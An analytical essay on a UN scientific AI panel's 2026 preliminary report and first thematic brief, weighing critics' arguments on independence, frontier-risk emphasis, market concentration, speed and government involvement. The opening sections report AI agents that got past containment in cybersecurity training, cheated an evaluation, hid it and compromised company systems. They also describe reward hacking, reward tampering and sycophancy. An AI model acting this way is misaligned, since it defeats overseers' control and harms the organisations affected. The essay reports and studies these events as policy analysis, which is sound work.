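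*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's official page for its brief, describes how agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past the limits meant to contain them between May and July 2026. The agents cheated in an evaluation, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems at OpenAI and a second company. No human directed the individual steps. About 1,200 agents took part in the exchanges that investigators examined, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a republished UN News story. The Panel's members relied on disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by METR and other research.

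In the press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that researchers had long thought could lead to loss of control:

- a misaligned goal
- the capability to pursue it
- an environment that allows it

He said that all three had occurred together that summer in a real system rather than in a laboratory. The list is useful because each condition points to a different remedy. Developers can change how they train agents, limit what the agents can do, or contain them better. The list also doesn't rely on the concept of AGI.

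The Panel's immediate lesson from the breach is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. Its graver concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. The brief explains that this can happen through reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with the scoring itself. Better security would help with the first problem but might fail against the second once agents understand the safeguards and can plan around them.

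The Panel concludes from this that stopping one incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control agents, especially more capable ones. This conclusion is modest and hard to dispute. The press release goes further, saying that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". A single breach in which someone neglected ordinary precautions cannot establish that. The claim depends on the wider research, in which Bengio says others have also observed misaligned goals.

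The brief does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability or timing, but the Panel's members refuse to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. They define loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The summer's events were at most a partial and temporary case by that definition, because people eventually stopped the agents.

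The Panel writes that a local failure could spread across companies and borders, and that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. It raises the possibility that AI safety now bears on the shared security of states as well as on how companies run themselves. It then reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle comparable risks, and presents their methods as options, not recommendations. Qinghua Lu, a Panel member who specialises in AI engineering, was more direct in the press release. She said incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards might not be enough for more capable agents, and that people needed to develop new protections.

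After September, it was hard to argue that the Panel neglected advanced AI. It had chosen to write about agents that escape control instead of several subjects it had planned to cover, and it released the paper while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly.

### The complaint that frontier risk gets too much attention

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden objected to its priorities. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the UN advisory body that first recommended the Panel. Their article, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), is mainly about funding and interests, but they also ask why the report emphasizes frontier AI (the most capable current models) and catastrophic risk. They write that widespread harms and inequalities from existing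 AI get "much thinner treatment".

They add that this emphasis matches the research of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they argue that unless the Panel explains how it chose and ranked its topics, readers cannot tell whether a topic is prominent because it matters most or because of who sits on the Panel.

They are right that an explanation is missing. The executive summary of the preliminary report says that it focuses on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but not how the members chose them. Given how divided the members apparently were over present and future harms, a page explaining the choice would have been more useful than several of the statistics.

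The claim about thin treatment does not hold up well. Of the eight general findings, only two are mainly about the abilities of advanced models and the difficulty of controlling them. Others concern unequal access, languages, disinformation and human rights. The domains on human rights, information, culture and children together take up more pages than the one on AI science. They also give specifics, including an estimate that people have made sexualised deepfakes of 1.2 million children in eleven countries. A box on languages describes how machine translation for Tigrinya, which millions speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides".

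The order of the findings and the publicity about them give the critics a better argument. The first general finding is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On the official web page, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the failure of safeguards to keep pace its "central warning". *AI explained*, a UN News article (Dickinson, 2026), also begins with AI moving faster than governments. Someone who read only the headlines would probably remember frontier AI, but the executive summary's section on risks starts with abuse images, mental health and disinformation, and mentions catastrophe only after the words "Looking ahead".

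The reference list partly supports the suspicion that members' own research shaped the report. For the idea of an "evidence dilemma", that governments must decide before good evidence exists or wait until it may be too late, the members cite the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first author is Bengio. They cite that work repeatedly, and it appears in the list twice under different numbers. But they also drew on members' work for other subjects. Much of the discussion of neglected languages relies on a paper co-written by Anna Korhonen, a member from Finland. The report's explanation of why chatbots write fluent falsehoods comes from an article by Bernhard Schölkopf, a member from Germany, and a co-author. Experts tend to write about what they know. This pattern strengthens the case for a published method, but it does not show a tilt towards catastrophe.

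If Glenn reported Bengio accurately, the critics also misjudged the balance of opinion inside the Panel, and the passages on loss of control stayed in even though most members were sceptical.

Tucker and colleagues also object that the report dwells on how inadequate governance is for frontier models instead of building on rules already in force, such as the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and China's binding rules on algorithms. They fear that governments will conclude that existing law is useless and improvise. Their example of such improvising is a US export-control order of June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days before officials reversed it. The report does say little about these laws. It mentions the EU's coming duty to report serious incidents but hardly examines how well particular laws work. Yet the Panel's members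 also write that "Most instruments needed already exist" and that the open question is how to apply them, which is close to the critics' position.

The underlying disagreement is about what to do when evidence is uneven. Researchers can count deepfakes and test translations, so a body that reviews evidence has more to work with on those subjects, and the victims need help now. There is no comparable data on losses of control that have not happened, but waiting for it is risky if, as the AGI expert group feared, people cannot recover from the first serious case. The Panel cannot settle this by counting studies, and it would be a mistake to drop either subject.

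The two kinds of harm also overlap more than the dispute suggests. Sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users, is a present harm that the report links to several deaths. The members also classify it as an alignment failure, because the training rewarded approval instead of accuracy or care. A developer who could reliably train a model to put users' interests above their approval would make progress on both kinds of harm.

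In October, three of the five Umeå researchers criticized the thematic brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026). They ask why the Panel chose this incident over others, and argue that the Panel treated the breach primarily as a failure of model alignment when it was a failure of corporate oversight. In their view, this makes corporate misconduct look like a technical mystery and sidelines the established remedy of holding the company liable.

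The choice of incident seems easy to defend, because it was recent, two companies had disclosed details and METR had investigated. The charge about framing is partly fair. The Panel did not overlook the companies' part, since its first explanation was the neglect of basic security and one of its three conditions was an environment that allows the harm. But it called misaligned goals the graver concern, and Bengio's comments were about training methods rather than who should pay. The preliminary report had said that liability rules needed to consider who has operational control over an agent. The brief would have been more useful to governments if it had explained how courts might apply such rules to OpenAI, which it could have done without recommending anything.

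### Salvaggio on the missing designer

Salvaggio's objection starts from the Panel's definition of AI. He compares it with three earlier official ones and argues, based on two details of wording, that the people who build AI have gradually disappeared from the definitions.

| Definition | Where the system's objectives come from | Does it describe the system as designed? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | Yes |
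| OECD, revised in 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | Yes |
| The Panel, 2026 | No mention | No |

Salvaggio calls the result "the system from nowhere", a machine that seems to act without anyone having made it. He thinks this matters because countries without their own AI researchers may rely on the Panel to understand the subject. He objects, for example, to the report's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations. He replies that companies strengthened the tendency by training models on human feedback, and that executives then released the models because their business depends on keeping users engaged. He makes the same point about deception, saying that developers gave models prompts in which lying was one way to reach the objective.

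He reads the definitions correctly, but they do not show a steady decline, because the EU restored the reference to design a year before the Panel existed. There was also a good reason to drop "human-defined" objectives. A misaligned agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it, so a definition limited to human-defined goals would fit it badly. No such reason applies to "designed", and the Panel could restore that word without making its definition less accurate.

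Salvaggio approves of one passage, on page 38 of the report, where the Panel writes that the primary drivers of harm are "design and deployment decisions", not individual outputs. He thinks the rest of the text undermines this point, and he wants the next report to start from it. The passage is narrower than he would like. It appears in the domain on human rights and democracy, and its claim is about systems that influence people by choosing what they see and whom to target, not about AI in general.

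But the passage is less isolated than Salvaggio suggests. Elsewhere the Panel writes that "AI persuasion is engineered, not inevitable" and that development and deployment choices shape it. It notes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and it wants companies to have legal incentives to develop safer systems. Salvaggio is therefore wrong to say that the people responsible for the harms are effectively absent. The Panel identifies them plainly when it discusses persuasion and market power, but less clearly when it discusses deception or defines AI. The members could fix this with fairly light editing.

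He is also unfair to write that the chapter on evidence relies on benchmarks without acknowledging their limits. The chapter explains that models can memorise answers, that many tests have become too easy and that models may detect that they are being tested. It does not, however, discuss whether a high score means that a model could do the corresponding job. On this point he quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who point out that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

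The Hugging Face breach complicates his account of deception. No person directed the agents' steps, so it would be misleading to say that developers had simply asked them to cheat. But OpenAI remains responsible for the training, tests and barriers it chose, whatever one calls the agents' behaviour, and the Panel could state both facts together.

Salvaggio's best point is that the Panel can stay neutral and still say clearly who trained a model and decided to release it. The rule against prescribing policy doesn't prevent this, because identifying a cause is different from recommending what to do about it. The IPCC says year after year that human activity causes global warming, and nobody thinks it has exceeded a scientific role by doing so.

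### Concentration of power

McNeil (2026), a doctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada, argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that the Panel recognises the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries but proposes nothing that would redistribute control. The report instead encourages countries to adopt AI and build the infrastructure for it, partly with private money, which McNeil thinks could deepen their dependence on the companies that already dominate. A country with its own data centres and firms to run them may still need NVIDIA's chips, Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models.

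The Panel recognises the problem. In several steps of the supply chain, a single company has at least 80% of the world market. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The private sector produced 91% of them. The members warn that such concentration could let firms charge high prices, influence their own regulators and escape accountability. They also warn that countries relying on foreign models may gain access to AI while losing practical control over it. McNeil quotes that warning with approval and credits the Panel with confronting the economics of AI more directly than earlier UN documents did.

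He somewhat exaggerates the Panel's enthusiasm. He says it advocates rapid global diffusion, but the Panel lists "rapid, unchecked deployment" among the dangers and repeatedly writes that access alone does not bring benefits. He also presents a UN-backed global AI fund as the Panel's proposed response to dependence, but the Panel attributes the proposal to the Secretary-General and says only that such financing "may help".

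The other options in the report are investment in local computing, training schemes, cheaper access for local developers, coalitions of countries that pool their resources, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Most of these widen access without changing who owns the underlying technology. Open-weight models do shift some control, because the company that made one cannot take it back, although the Panel points out that the company also cannot stop people from misusing it. McNeil is therefore right that structural reform is missing. The Panel leaves how competition law should adapt to AI for deeper study.

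The obvious defence is that the Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, so it cannot tell governments to break up companies or take over their data centres. Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, says the Panel makes no recommendations in order to keep its work strictly evidence-based and protect it from becoming politicised. McNeil concedes that the UN could not impose redistribution anyway, but replies that choosing which risks and remedies to discuss is political even when the evidence is sound.

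The mandate answers only part of his complaint, because the members do not follow it consistently. On disinformation, they write that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. On the UN's own role, they call a UN-based platform for dialogue with AI developers a promising option. The mandate therefore cannot fully explain their caution about market power, and it does not prevent them from examining options. They could review what happened when governments applied competition law to other digital markets, built public computing facilities or forced dominant firms to share infrastructure, and report what worked without recommending any of it. They used this method for aviation and nuclear power in the September brief, and the planned brief on governance instruments would be a natural place to use it again.

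## Whether forty part-time experts can keep up with AI

By the summer of 2026, the Panel's members were considering seven briefs, including the one on governance instruments, on top of a full report due in May 2027. All forty have other work, and the UN does not pay them for this. Some commentators doubted that such a group could keep up with AI even before anyone knew who its members would be.

### Doubts about time, rules and money

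The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, published its doubts on 10 October 2025, when candidates could still apply. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) argues that international bodies that represent many countries and aim for consensus are badly suited to a fast-changing technology, and probably no better at handling an unforeseen crisis. It also raises concerns about funding. Producing reports costs money even when the members are unpaid, and the UN depends on its member states, most of all the United States, whose government was planning to reassess every international organisation. Experts in poorer countries might already lack resources in their own jobs, which would make it hard to recruit enough of them and could lower the quality of the work.

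The Panel had plenty of applicants, but it is harder to tell whether a member at a poorly funded institution can give it as many hours as a professor at a rich one. Ressa told the General Assembly in June that the "global majority", meaning people from developing countries, had "a very deep voice" in the Panel's debates and pressed for attention to AI's opportunities. That suggests they took a full part, although a co-chair was unlikely to say otherwise. Several of these members also work at universities in Europe or the United States, so their participation is weak evidence about the conditions AEI had in mind.

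Oweke was more worried about rules. At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), an assembly of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, how reports are prepared and approved, and who decides what. A smaller bureau applies them. The Panel started without such rules because governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. Its co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs had to write and apply the rules while the members were also writing a report.

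Oweke called this "a tall order for any group" and thought it even harder for forty people scattered around the world who met mostly online and, for the most part, did not know how the UN works. He also saw an advantage in the members' freedom to choose their own methods.

### How the members wrote the first report

Guterres told the members at their first meeting that they were "in a race against time", according to UN News' *The world is looking to you for clarity*. They published their report 139 days after the Assembly appointed them.

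At their first briefing to the Assembly, on 19 June, Bengio and Ressa explained how the members had worked (automatic record at UN Transcripts). The members had chosen seven themes, which became the report's domains, and formed a working group for each. They ranked the groups and joined the one where they thought their expertise would help most. Each group had a volunteer facilitator who kept it on schedule, circulated drafts and raised problems at a weekly meeting of the whole Panel, but had no more say over the text than anyone else. Any member could read another group's drafts or sit in on its meetings.

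In its report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says it held more than 60 meetings online and one in person. Most members had two or three meetings a week, besides the reading and writing.

The in-person meeting in Madrid lasted three days and changed how the members worked. With less than three months to go, they created an editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group. It met weekly, made urgent decisions about the text and ensured that no task was overlooked. Any member could attend. Bengio called it an "agile group", and it presumably spared members from bringing every small question to all forty.

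In Madrid, the members also agreed on a rule to keep one member's strong objection to a statement from stalling the whole report. Each member would read the finished text and either approve it or not. Anyone who refused could have the disagreement stated at the end of the report, but could not stop its publication. Nobody refused, according to Bengio, because the members negotiated their differences beforehand. The rule probably still saved a good deal of time, since nobody could win a concession by threatening to block the report.

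The writing was still hurried. Ressa said at the 1 July press conference, according to the UN transcript, the members had written the report in about a month and a half. That is roughly a third of the time since their appointment. They presumably spent much of the rest deciding how to work, which supports Oweke's point.

The haste shows in the reference list. More than a dozen works appear at least twice among its 386 entries, apparently because nobody merged the working groups' lists. Two entries on healthcare tools for African languages have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one is wrong. These errors do not undermine the main findings, but they make claims harder to check, and an outside reviewer would probably have caught them.

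Bengio told the Assembly that the report was preliminary because the few months between the appointments and the July meeting in Geneva were not enough to produce a comprehensive one. The members present it as a baseline for later, wider consultation with outside experts. Bengio described the 2027 report as the Panel's first annual report, but the Panel calls it the "next" one on its website, so it is not quite clear whether the preliminary report fulfilled the duty to report every year or postponed it.

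Ressa cautioned the Assembly that forty scientists who have to agree tend to settle on moderate positions, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. Governments were therefore about to receive "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", she said. She repeated the phrase on 1 July and called the contents the minimum on which all the members agreed.

She is right that a consensus text leaves out warnings that only some members accept. But it also leaves out disputed hopes, so a government cannot assume that everything missing is bad news. "The minimum" is also a little too strong, because Bengio said the members sometimes wrote what a sufficient majority accepted. The deadline limited the text too, since a finding that needs two months of negotiation cannot get into a report written in six weeks, however good the evidence. The 2027 report could therefore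 go further even if no member's views change.

### What a yearly report gains and loses

An IPBES assessment cycle takes about three years, roughly half as long as the IPCC's. Oweke calls these cycles "infamously long", but says they allow extensive review of drafts, so that the final text stands up to scientific scrutiny.

Judging by the Panel's own figures, its members cannot take much longer than a year over each report. According to the summary of their report, the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, so it grows by a factor of about 3.3 to 8 in a year. Suppose that when one annual report comes out, the best AI agent can do a job that takes an expert ten hours. By the next report, it could do a job that takes 33 to 80 hours, or about four working days to two working weeks.

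The same calculation for the slower bodies gives much larger numbers:

| Body | Length of cycle | Growth if task length doubles every seven months | Growth if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Panel | 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| IPBES | 3 years | 35 times | 512 times |
| IPCC | 6 years | about 1,250 times | about 262,000 times |

There is no good reason to expect the trend to hold for six years, so the bottom row mainly shows that the IPCC's timetable would be useless for this part of the subject.

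Other parts of the report will go out of date more slowly. In a year, most languages will probably still lack good AI tools, and a handful of companies will still control the supply of advanced chips. A yearly report is frequent enough for those subjects. The members can also keep the fast-changing parts useful for longer by giving trends as well as scores. A test result from May is soon out of date, but a reader who knows how fast results have been improving can roughly estimate where they stand in December. Bengio suggested something similar on 1 July, when he said that AI progress might stall or continue exponentially, and that governments should prepare for both.

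Writing faster would remove only a small part of the delay, because most of it comes before the Panel's work begins. The report's data run through May, so they were about a month old on publication, and task length would have grown by 10% to 20% in that month. The studies the report draws on can be far older. Bengio told reporters that research on AI and jobs takes one or two years. Task length grows 11- to 64-fold in two years, so by the time the Panel cites a labour study, the AI that workers used in it may be much weaker than what their employers can buy. The members do keep up when their sources are published quickly. Ressa pointed out that the report has a box on Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April.

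She thought that giving outsiders more access would shorten the longer delay. At present, she said, only developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, and everyone else relies on what developers choose to share. If official statisticians and independent evaluators had access that protected users' privacy, they could measure AI's effects on work instead of forecasting them. Neither more staff for the Panel nor more frequent reports would solve this problem.

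The main drawback of working so quickly is the loss of outside review. Members could read each other's drafts, which is a useful check, but they had all agreed to the same plan and faced the same deadline, so they had a reason to let weak passages through that outsiders would not. On 19 June Bengio spoke only of "potentially" setting up a way to consult experts beyond the Panel. The British delegate asked whether the members would publish their methodology, and Ethiopia's asked what gaps in method they had run into. The co-chairs explained who had met and how often, but not how the groups searched the literature or chose between studies that disagreed. A month of outside review would be a good use of some of the extra time before May 2027.

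### Whether thematic briefs close the gap

On 19 June, the European Union's delegate said that AI was changing faster than an annual report could follow and asked what the Panel would do between reports. The co-chairs answered that it would produce thematic briefs.

The first brief was a fair test of whether the Panel can keep up with AI. The Panel published its account of the Hugging Face breach seven to twelve weeks after the incident ended in July. In twelve weeks, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by a factor of at most 1.6, compared with up to 8 in a year. The members could work this quickly partly because METR and the two companies had already investigated the breach. The Panel would take much longer to report on an incident that a company kept quiet, if it reported on it at all.

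Oweke had warned in June that briefs would get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The members were open about this and labelled the September text an "advance unedited version". Even the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), shows a lack of editing, with one long sentence appearing twice in the same quotation.

Tucker and colleagues found a more important lapse in the brief itself. The Panel explains there that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. Yet it later writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of their group. The critics are right that this sentence breaks the Panel's own rule, and a reviewer could have caught it in an afternoon. The critics also think the text agents produce is no guide to motives at all, which many researchers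 would dispute.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a sensible way to deal with such mistakes. It promises on the brief's web page to post updated versions at the same address and list the earlier ones below. Publishing early and correcting in public suits a subject like this, provided the corrections do appear and readers can see what changed.

The number of briefs is a bigger limitation. By the end of September the Panel had published only one. The EU's delegate alone had suggested nine topics, among them education, cybersecurity and the labour market. Other delegations wanted attention to people with disabilities, humanitarian work, technology transfer, and renewable energy for data centres. One brief is little evidence of the Panel's pace, but if it published one every three months, the EU's list would take more than two years.

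Briefs can therefore keep governments informed about a few urgent events, but they cannot keep the whole report up to date. A short update of the main figures once or twice a year, with no new analysis, might do more to keep the report current than another brief, and would take less negotiation.

### The International AI Safety Report

The members could build on another group's review of the most technical part of their subject, published in early February 2026, days before the Assembly appointed them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than a hundred experts to assess what general-purpose AI can do, what risks are emerging and how to make it safer. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, in Britain, had asked for a series of such reports. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to the advisory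 panel, and Bengio is the chair.

That team had more time. The list of contributors in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives February to July 2025 as the planning phase, about as long as the Panel had for its entire first report.

On 19 June the British delegate asked how the Panel would avoid duplicating this work. Ressa nearly missed the question, but as the meeting was closing she asked to speak again. She said that the safety report had been an important source and that the members had relied on its synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. Her answer did not explain what each report should cover.

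Some of the Panel's text duplicates the safety report, mostly on AI capabilities, security and control. The Panel also covers farming, languages, child safety, jobs and human rights, which are outside the safety report's main subject. Its members had six weeks and met two or three times a week. If they had tried to repeat the work of a hundred experts in that time, the result would have been worse, so it made sense to borrow a recent technical review and spend their hours on the other subjects.

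Borrowing has drawbacks. When the two reports agree about the risk of losing control of AI, a minister might mistake this for two independent judgements, although one report drew on the other and Bengio helped lead both. An error in the first could also pass unchecked into the second. The members could reduce these risks by stating in the 2027 report which technical findings they adopted and which they examined themselves. Bengio's time is also limited, since he leads both efforts and remains an active researcher.

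### Staff and money for the 2027 report

The preliminary report names 21 UN staff who supported the Panel. Nine of them, from five UN bodies, served as rapporteurs. Others handled coordination, communications, fundraising and logistics. Only three people, at the United Nations University, helped the members draft and edit. That is very few for forty authors writing in seven groups, and may explain the state of the reference list. A few more editors would cost little compared with most UN activities and would free the scientists to work on the evidence.

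AEI's worry about money has proved partly justified. The Panel published on time, but the secretariat writes that the members could not have carried out their responsibilities without contributions from three governments and a foundation. It does not give the amounts. Bengio also publicly asked member states to pay for further meetings, which suggests that nobody had yet promised enough.

The UN itself is short of cash. Guterres said on 1 July that member states often pay late or not in full, yet the UN had to return "unspent" funds it had never received. The day before, the Assembly had agreed to a trial in which the UN returns such funds only if it has the cash. The trial should help the offices that lend staff to the Panel, but it does not give the Panel its own budget.

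The members have about ten months between the preliminary report and the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, roughly twice as long as they had before the first. They also start with working groups, an editorial group and a rule for dissent, none of which existed when they were appointed. But they have promised more briefs and wider consultation, and delegations were invited to send further questions in writing.

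Before their terms end, the panel's forty members will probably write only two full reports together, in 2027 and 2028. Unless they write down their procedures, the next members will have to work them out again. Publishing the procedures would also answer the British delegate's question about methodology.

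## Independence from governments and from the UN

Oweke describes a central dilemma for any body that passes scientific findings to governments. The findings lose scientific credibility if governments are too involved in the work, but governments that have no part in it may see the results as irrelevant to their decisions. Written procedures would also help with this problem, which extra time cannot solve.

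In his account, credibility comes from rigorous methods and the freedom to publish evidence that governments would rather not see. Governments grant political legitimacy to bodies that respond to their priorities and represent countries like theirs. Governments tend to trust a report more when they have a say over it, while outside scientists tend to trust it less.

### How the IPCC shares the work

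Governments help set the questions for an IPCC assessment. Scientists then form working groups on the physical climate, on impacts and adaptation, and on limiting climate change, and write a long assessment of the peer-reviewed literature. Governments review the drafts, and representatives of 195 member states then approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Because governments approve only the summary line by line, they can soften a sentence in it without rewriting the underlying evidence.

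Suppose the Panel worked this way and its draft summary said that current tests often fail to detect deception in leading AI models. A government whose companies build those models might insist on changing "often" to "sometimes", and it might succeed. The sentence would be weaker, but the government's officials could not easily deny the problem later because their government had agreed to the wording.

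Pouget and colleagues think this commitment is what makes the IPCC useful, because governments build the findings directly into national and international policy. They also value the debate itself, because the officials involved meet again in other negotiations. But the process is slow, and it takes money and expertise that many states lack. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise. According to Oweke, approval has also become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Governments also approve the summary at IPBES, the biodiversity body, but they usually examine it less closely.

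Line-by-line approval would probably do more damage to a report on AI than to one on climate change. Pouget and colleagues warn that political interests are most likely to dilute findings where the science is very uncertain, for example when scientists estimate the likelihood of future scenarios. AI is also more closely tied to strategic rivalry than climate change, and its effects are harder to measure. A panel of 195 governments might not have approved the preliminary report's passages on loss of control, a subject that is uncertain, strategically sensitive and hard to measure.

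### Where governments can reach the Panel

Governments had their main chance to influence the Panel before it was formed. They could nominate candidates during the open call, and Guterres had to give their nominations "due consideration" when he drew up his list. The other criteria listed in the Panel's FAQ are expertise, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and sexes. The FAQ does not specify how much a government's backing counted.

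The Assembly's vote gave governments limited power over who joined the panel. Guterres sent forty names for forty seats, and the Assembly voted on them together, so a government that disliked one candidate could object only by voting against the whole list or abstaining.

Since then, governments have had no formal control over what the members write, and no assembly of states approves the text. Each member has the legal status of a UN expert on mission and, according to the preliminary report, has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The Panel also writes that it had full discretion over the content.

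Members who serve in a personal capacity can still have ties to a state. On a page of the UN's information centre in Washington, Minkara lists government among the sectors from which the members come. The resolution excludes UN employees but not civil servants, and a promise to take no instructions from a government is harder for its own employees to keep.

Governments also keep some indirect influence. They fixed the dates of the Global Dialogue, so the Panel has to write to what Tucker and colleagues call a political calendar that it does not control. In 2026 this left members about six weeks for drafting. The next report is due in May 2027, about four months before the opening of the Assembly session that is scheduled to review the Panel's mandate. If the report offends many governments, the Panel will need their support soon afterwards.

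Tucker and colleagues also thought it unclear whether the Panel sets its own agenda. The preliminary report leaves this unsettled by ending with an offer to take on "new tasks as set by Member States". Accepting tasks from states would go further than the resolution, which lets them give their views. So far the offer looks like a courtesy. For their first thematic brief, the members chose a breach that had just happened rather than one of the topics that delegations had suggested in June.

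### The negotiations of 2025

This arrangement came out of a dispute between richer and poorer countries. Oweke writes that the developing countries' bloc wanted a larger part in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel guidance on administration and governance. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for governments to influence the Panel.

Oweke negotiated for the bloc, so his description of its request as tenuous deserves some caution. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), which Global Partners Digital, a group that campaigns for human rights in digital policy, wrote during the talks, makes the bloc's position sound much firmer. It describes a position centred on the primacy of member states, with little room for anyone else.

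Ressa gave the Assembly another explanation in June 2026. According to the transcript, she said independence had been contentious because developing countries know what it means to depend on systems they did not build, cannot inspect and do not control. She did not mention that these countries had also asked for more government involvement, but the two accounts are compatible. A country that relies on foreign companies for its AI may see its own government as its best protection, while a rich country with strong universities may worry more about politicians interfering with scientists.

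The drafts show how the method of choosing members changed:

- In February, a paper published by the UN called for open nominations overseen by a selection committee.
- The first full draft, dated 19 March, had two bodies. The Assembly would elect forty advisers, who would serve in a personal capacity, and the Secretary-General would appoint twenty experts.
- The next version proposed an independent appointment committee to help oversee the selection.
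- The UN's second revised draft, from June, dropped that committee. It had the Secretary-General recommend a closed list of forty people for the Assembly to appoint, which is what happened.

Global Partners Digital called the June draft "a clear regression" and asked negotiators to restore a broader role for people outside government. It argued that selection led only by states would be neither inclusive nor transparent. The Group of 77 and China also would not support the draft, but they wanted it to do more to help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws.

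The final resolution was somewhat stricter than the June draft, which only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest and did not limit how many members could share a nationality. The draft also had the Panel brief the Assembly once a year, while the resolution allows two briefings.

Global Partners Digital was partly right about what would follow. States did not lead the selection, because three UN bodies reviewed the applications and the Secretary-General chose the names. But no independent committee oversaw the process. Such a committee could have explained how the forty members were chosen from more than 2,600 applicants and examined the candidates' ties before the Assembly voted.

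### Designs that gave governments more

A year before the resolution, Pouget and colleagues had advised the UN to involve governments much more. They thought that no single report could be fast, rigorous, broad and politically accepted, so they recommended two. The UN would produce a wide-ranging report every few years with deep involvement from member states, roughly on the IPCC's model. Another organisation would publish a yearly assessment of the risks of advanced AI, led by independent scientists. Possible hosts were the OECD, the International Science Council and the network of national AI safety institutes.

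The paper warned against a purely scientist-led process at the UN, which might dilute the content on AI's risks, because the UN's wide membership would want many other subjects covered, and still fail to win the acceptance that comes from involving governments. The UN then set up a very similar process. The concern about dilution looks wrong so far, since the panel's members kept loss of control in their first report and gave it a whole brief in September. Whether the panel wins acceptance depends on what governments do with its reports. The independent assessment exists as the *International AI Safety Report*, so there are now two reports led by scientists and none that governments have approved.

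Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to fit government approval into a single year. Their plan, published at Oxford in April 2025 while the talks were under way, had three layers:

- a council of forty member states, which the Assembly would elect for three-year terms
- a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government
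- four working groups of 15 to 20 experts each, of whom up to three could have ties to industry

The council would approve the list of experts and, at the end of each year, the main report. The experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the council, or 27 of the forty states, voted to change it. Any state could add a footnote of dissent. This would prevent one government from holding up a sentence that everyone else accepts, which is the worst feature of approval by consensus.

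A weakness of the plan is that approving the whole report would also take a two-thirds vote, so fourteen states could block it. They could not rewrite passages themselves, but they could threaten to block the report unless the experts made the changes they wanted.

Richer countries might have disliked such a council because the developing countries' bloc could have had enough votes to change the text. The bloc has 134 members, and the Assembly has 193. If the forty seats mirrored the Assembly, the bloc would hold about 28 of them, one more than it needed. In practice the bloc often disagrees within itself, and Morse and colleagues wanted to reserve some seats for each region and include the leading AI countries. Still, a government that feared political interference could have worried about those votes.

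Governments can be involved with less loss of independence. For the 2024 interim edition of what is now the *International AI Safety Report*, experts representing thirty nations could comment on drafts and record their disagreement, while Bengio, as chair, kept full editorial control. Ireland's representative objected on record that the report's tone was "excessively negative", so readers could see the disagreement without Bengio having to change the text.

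| Body or proposal | Governments with a formal role | Their power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 195 | Approve the summary line by line |
| Morse and colleagues' plan | 40 | Change a passage if 27 agree; add a footnote alone |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2024 interim edition | 30, through their experts | Comment and dissent, but the chair decides |
| The Panel | None | None |

The Panel could adopt the arrangement in the third row without a new resolution. It could invite every member state to comment in writing on a draft, publish the comments, and leave its own members free to reject them. Governments seem to want something like this. In June 2026 South Korea asked to see the report before the Global Dialogue, Pakistan wanted early notice of its scope, and Canada asked how states could best engage with the Panel. A month of comments would not commit governments to the report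 the way approving the text would, but it would reduce the members' independence very little.

### Whether members split by country

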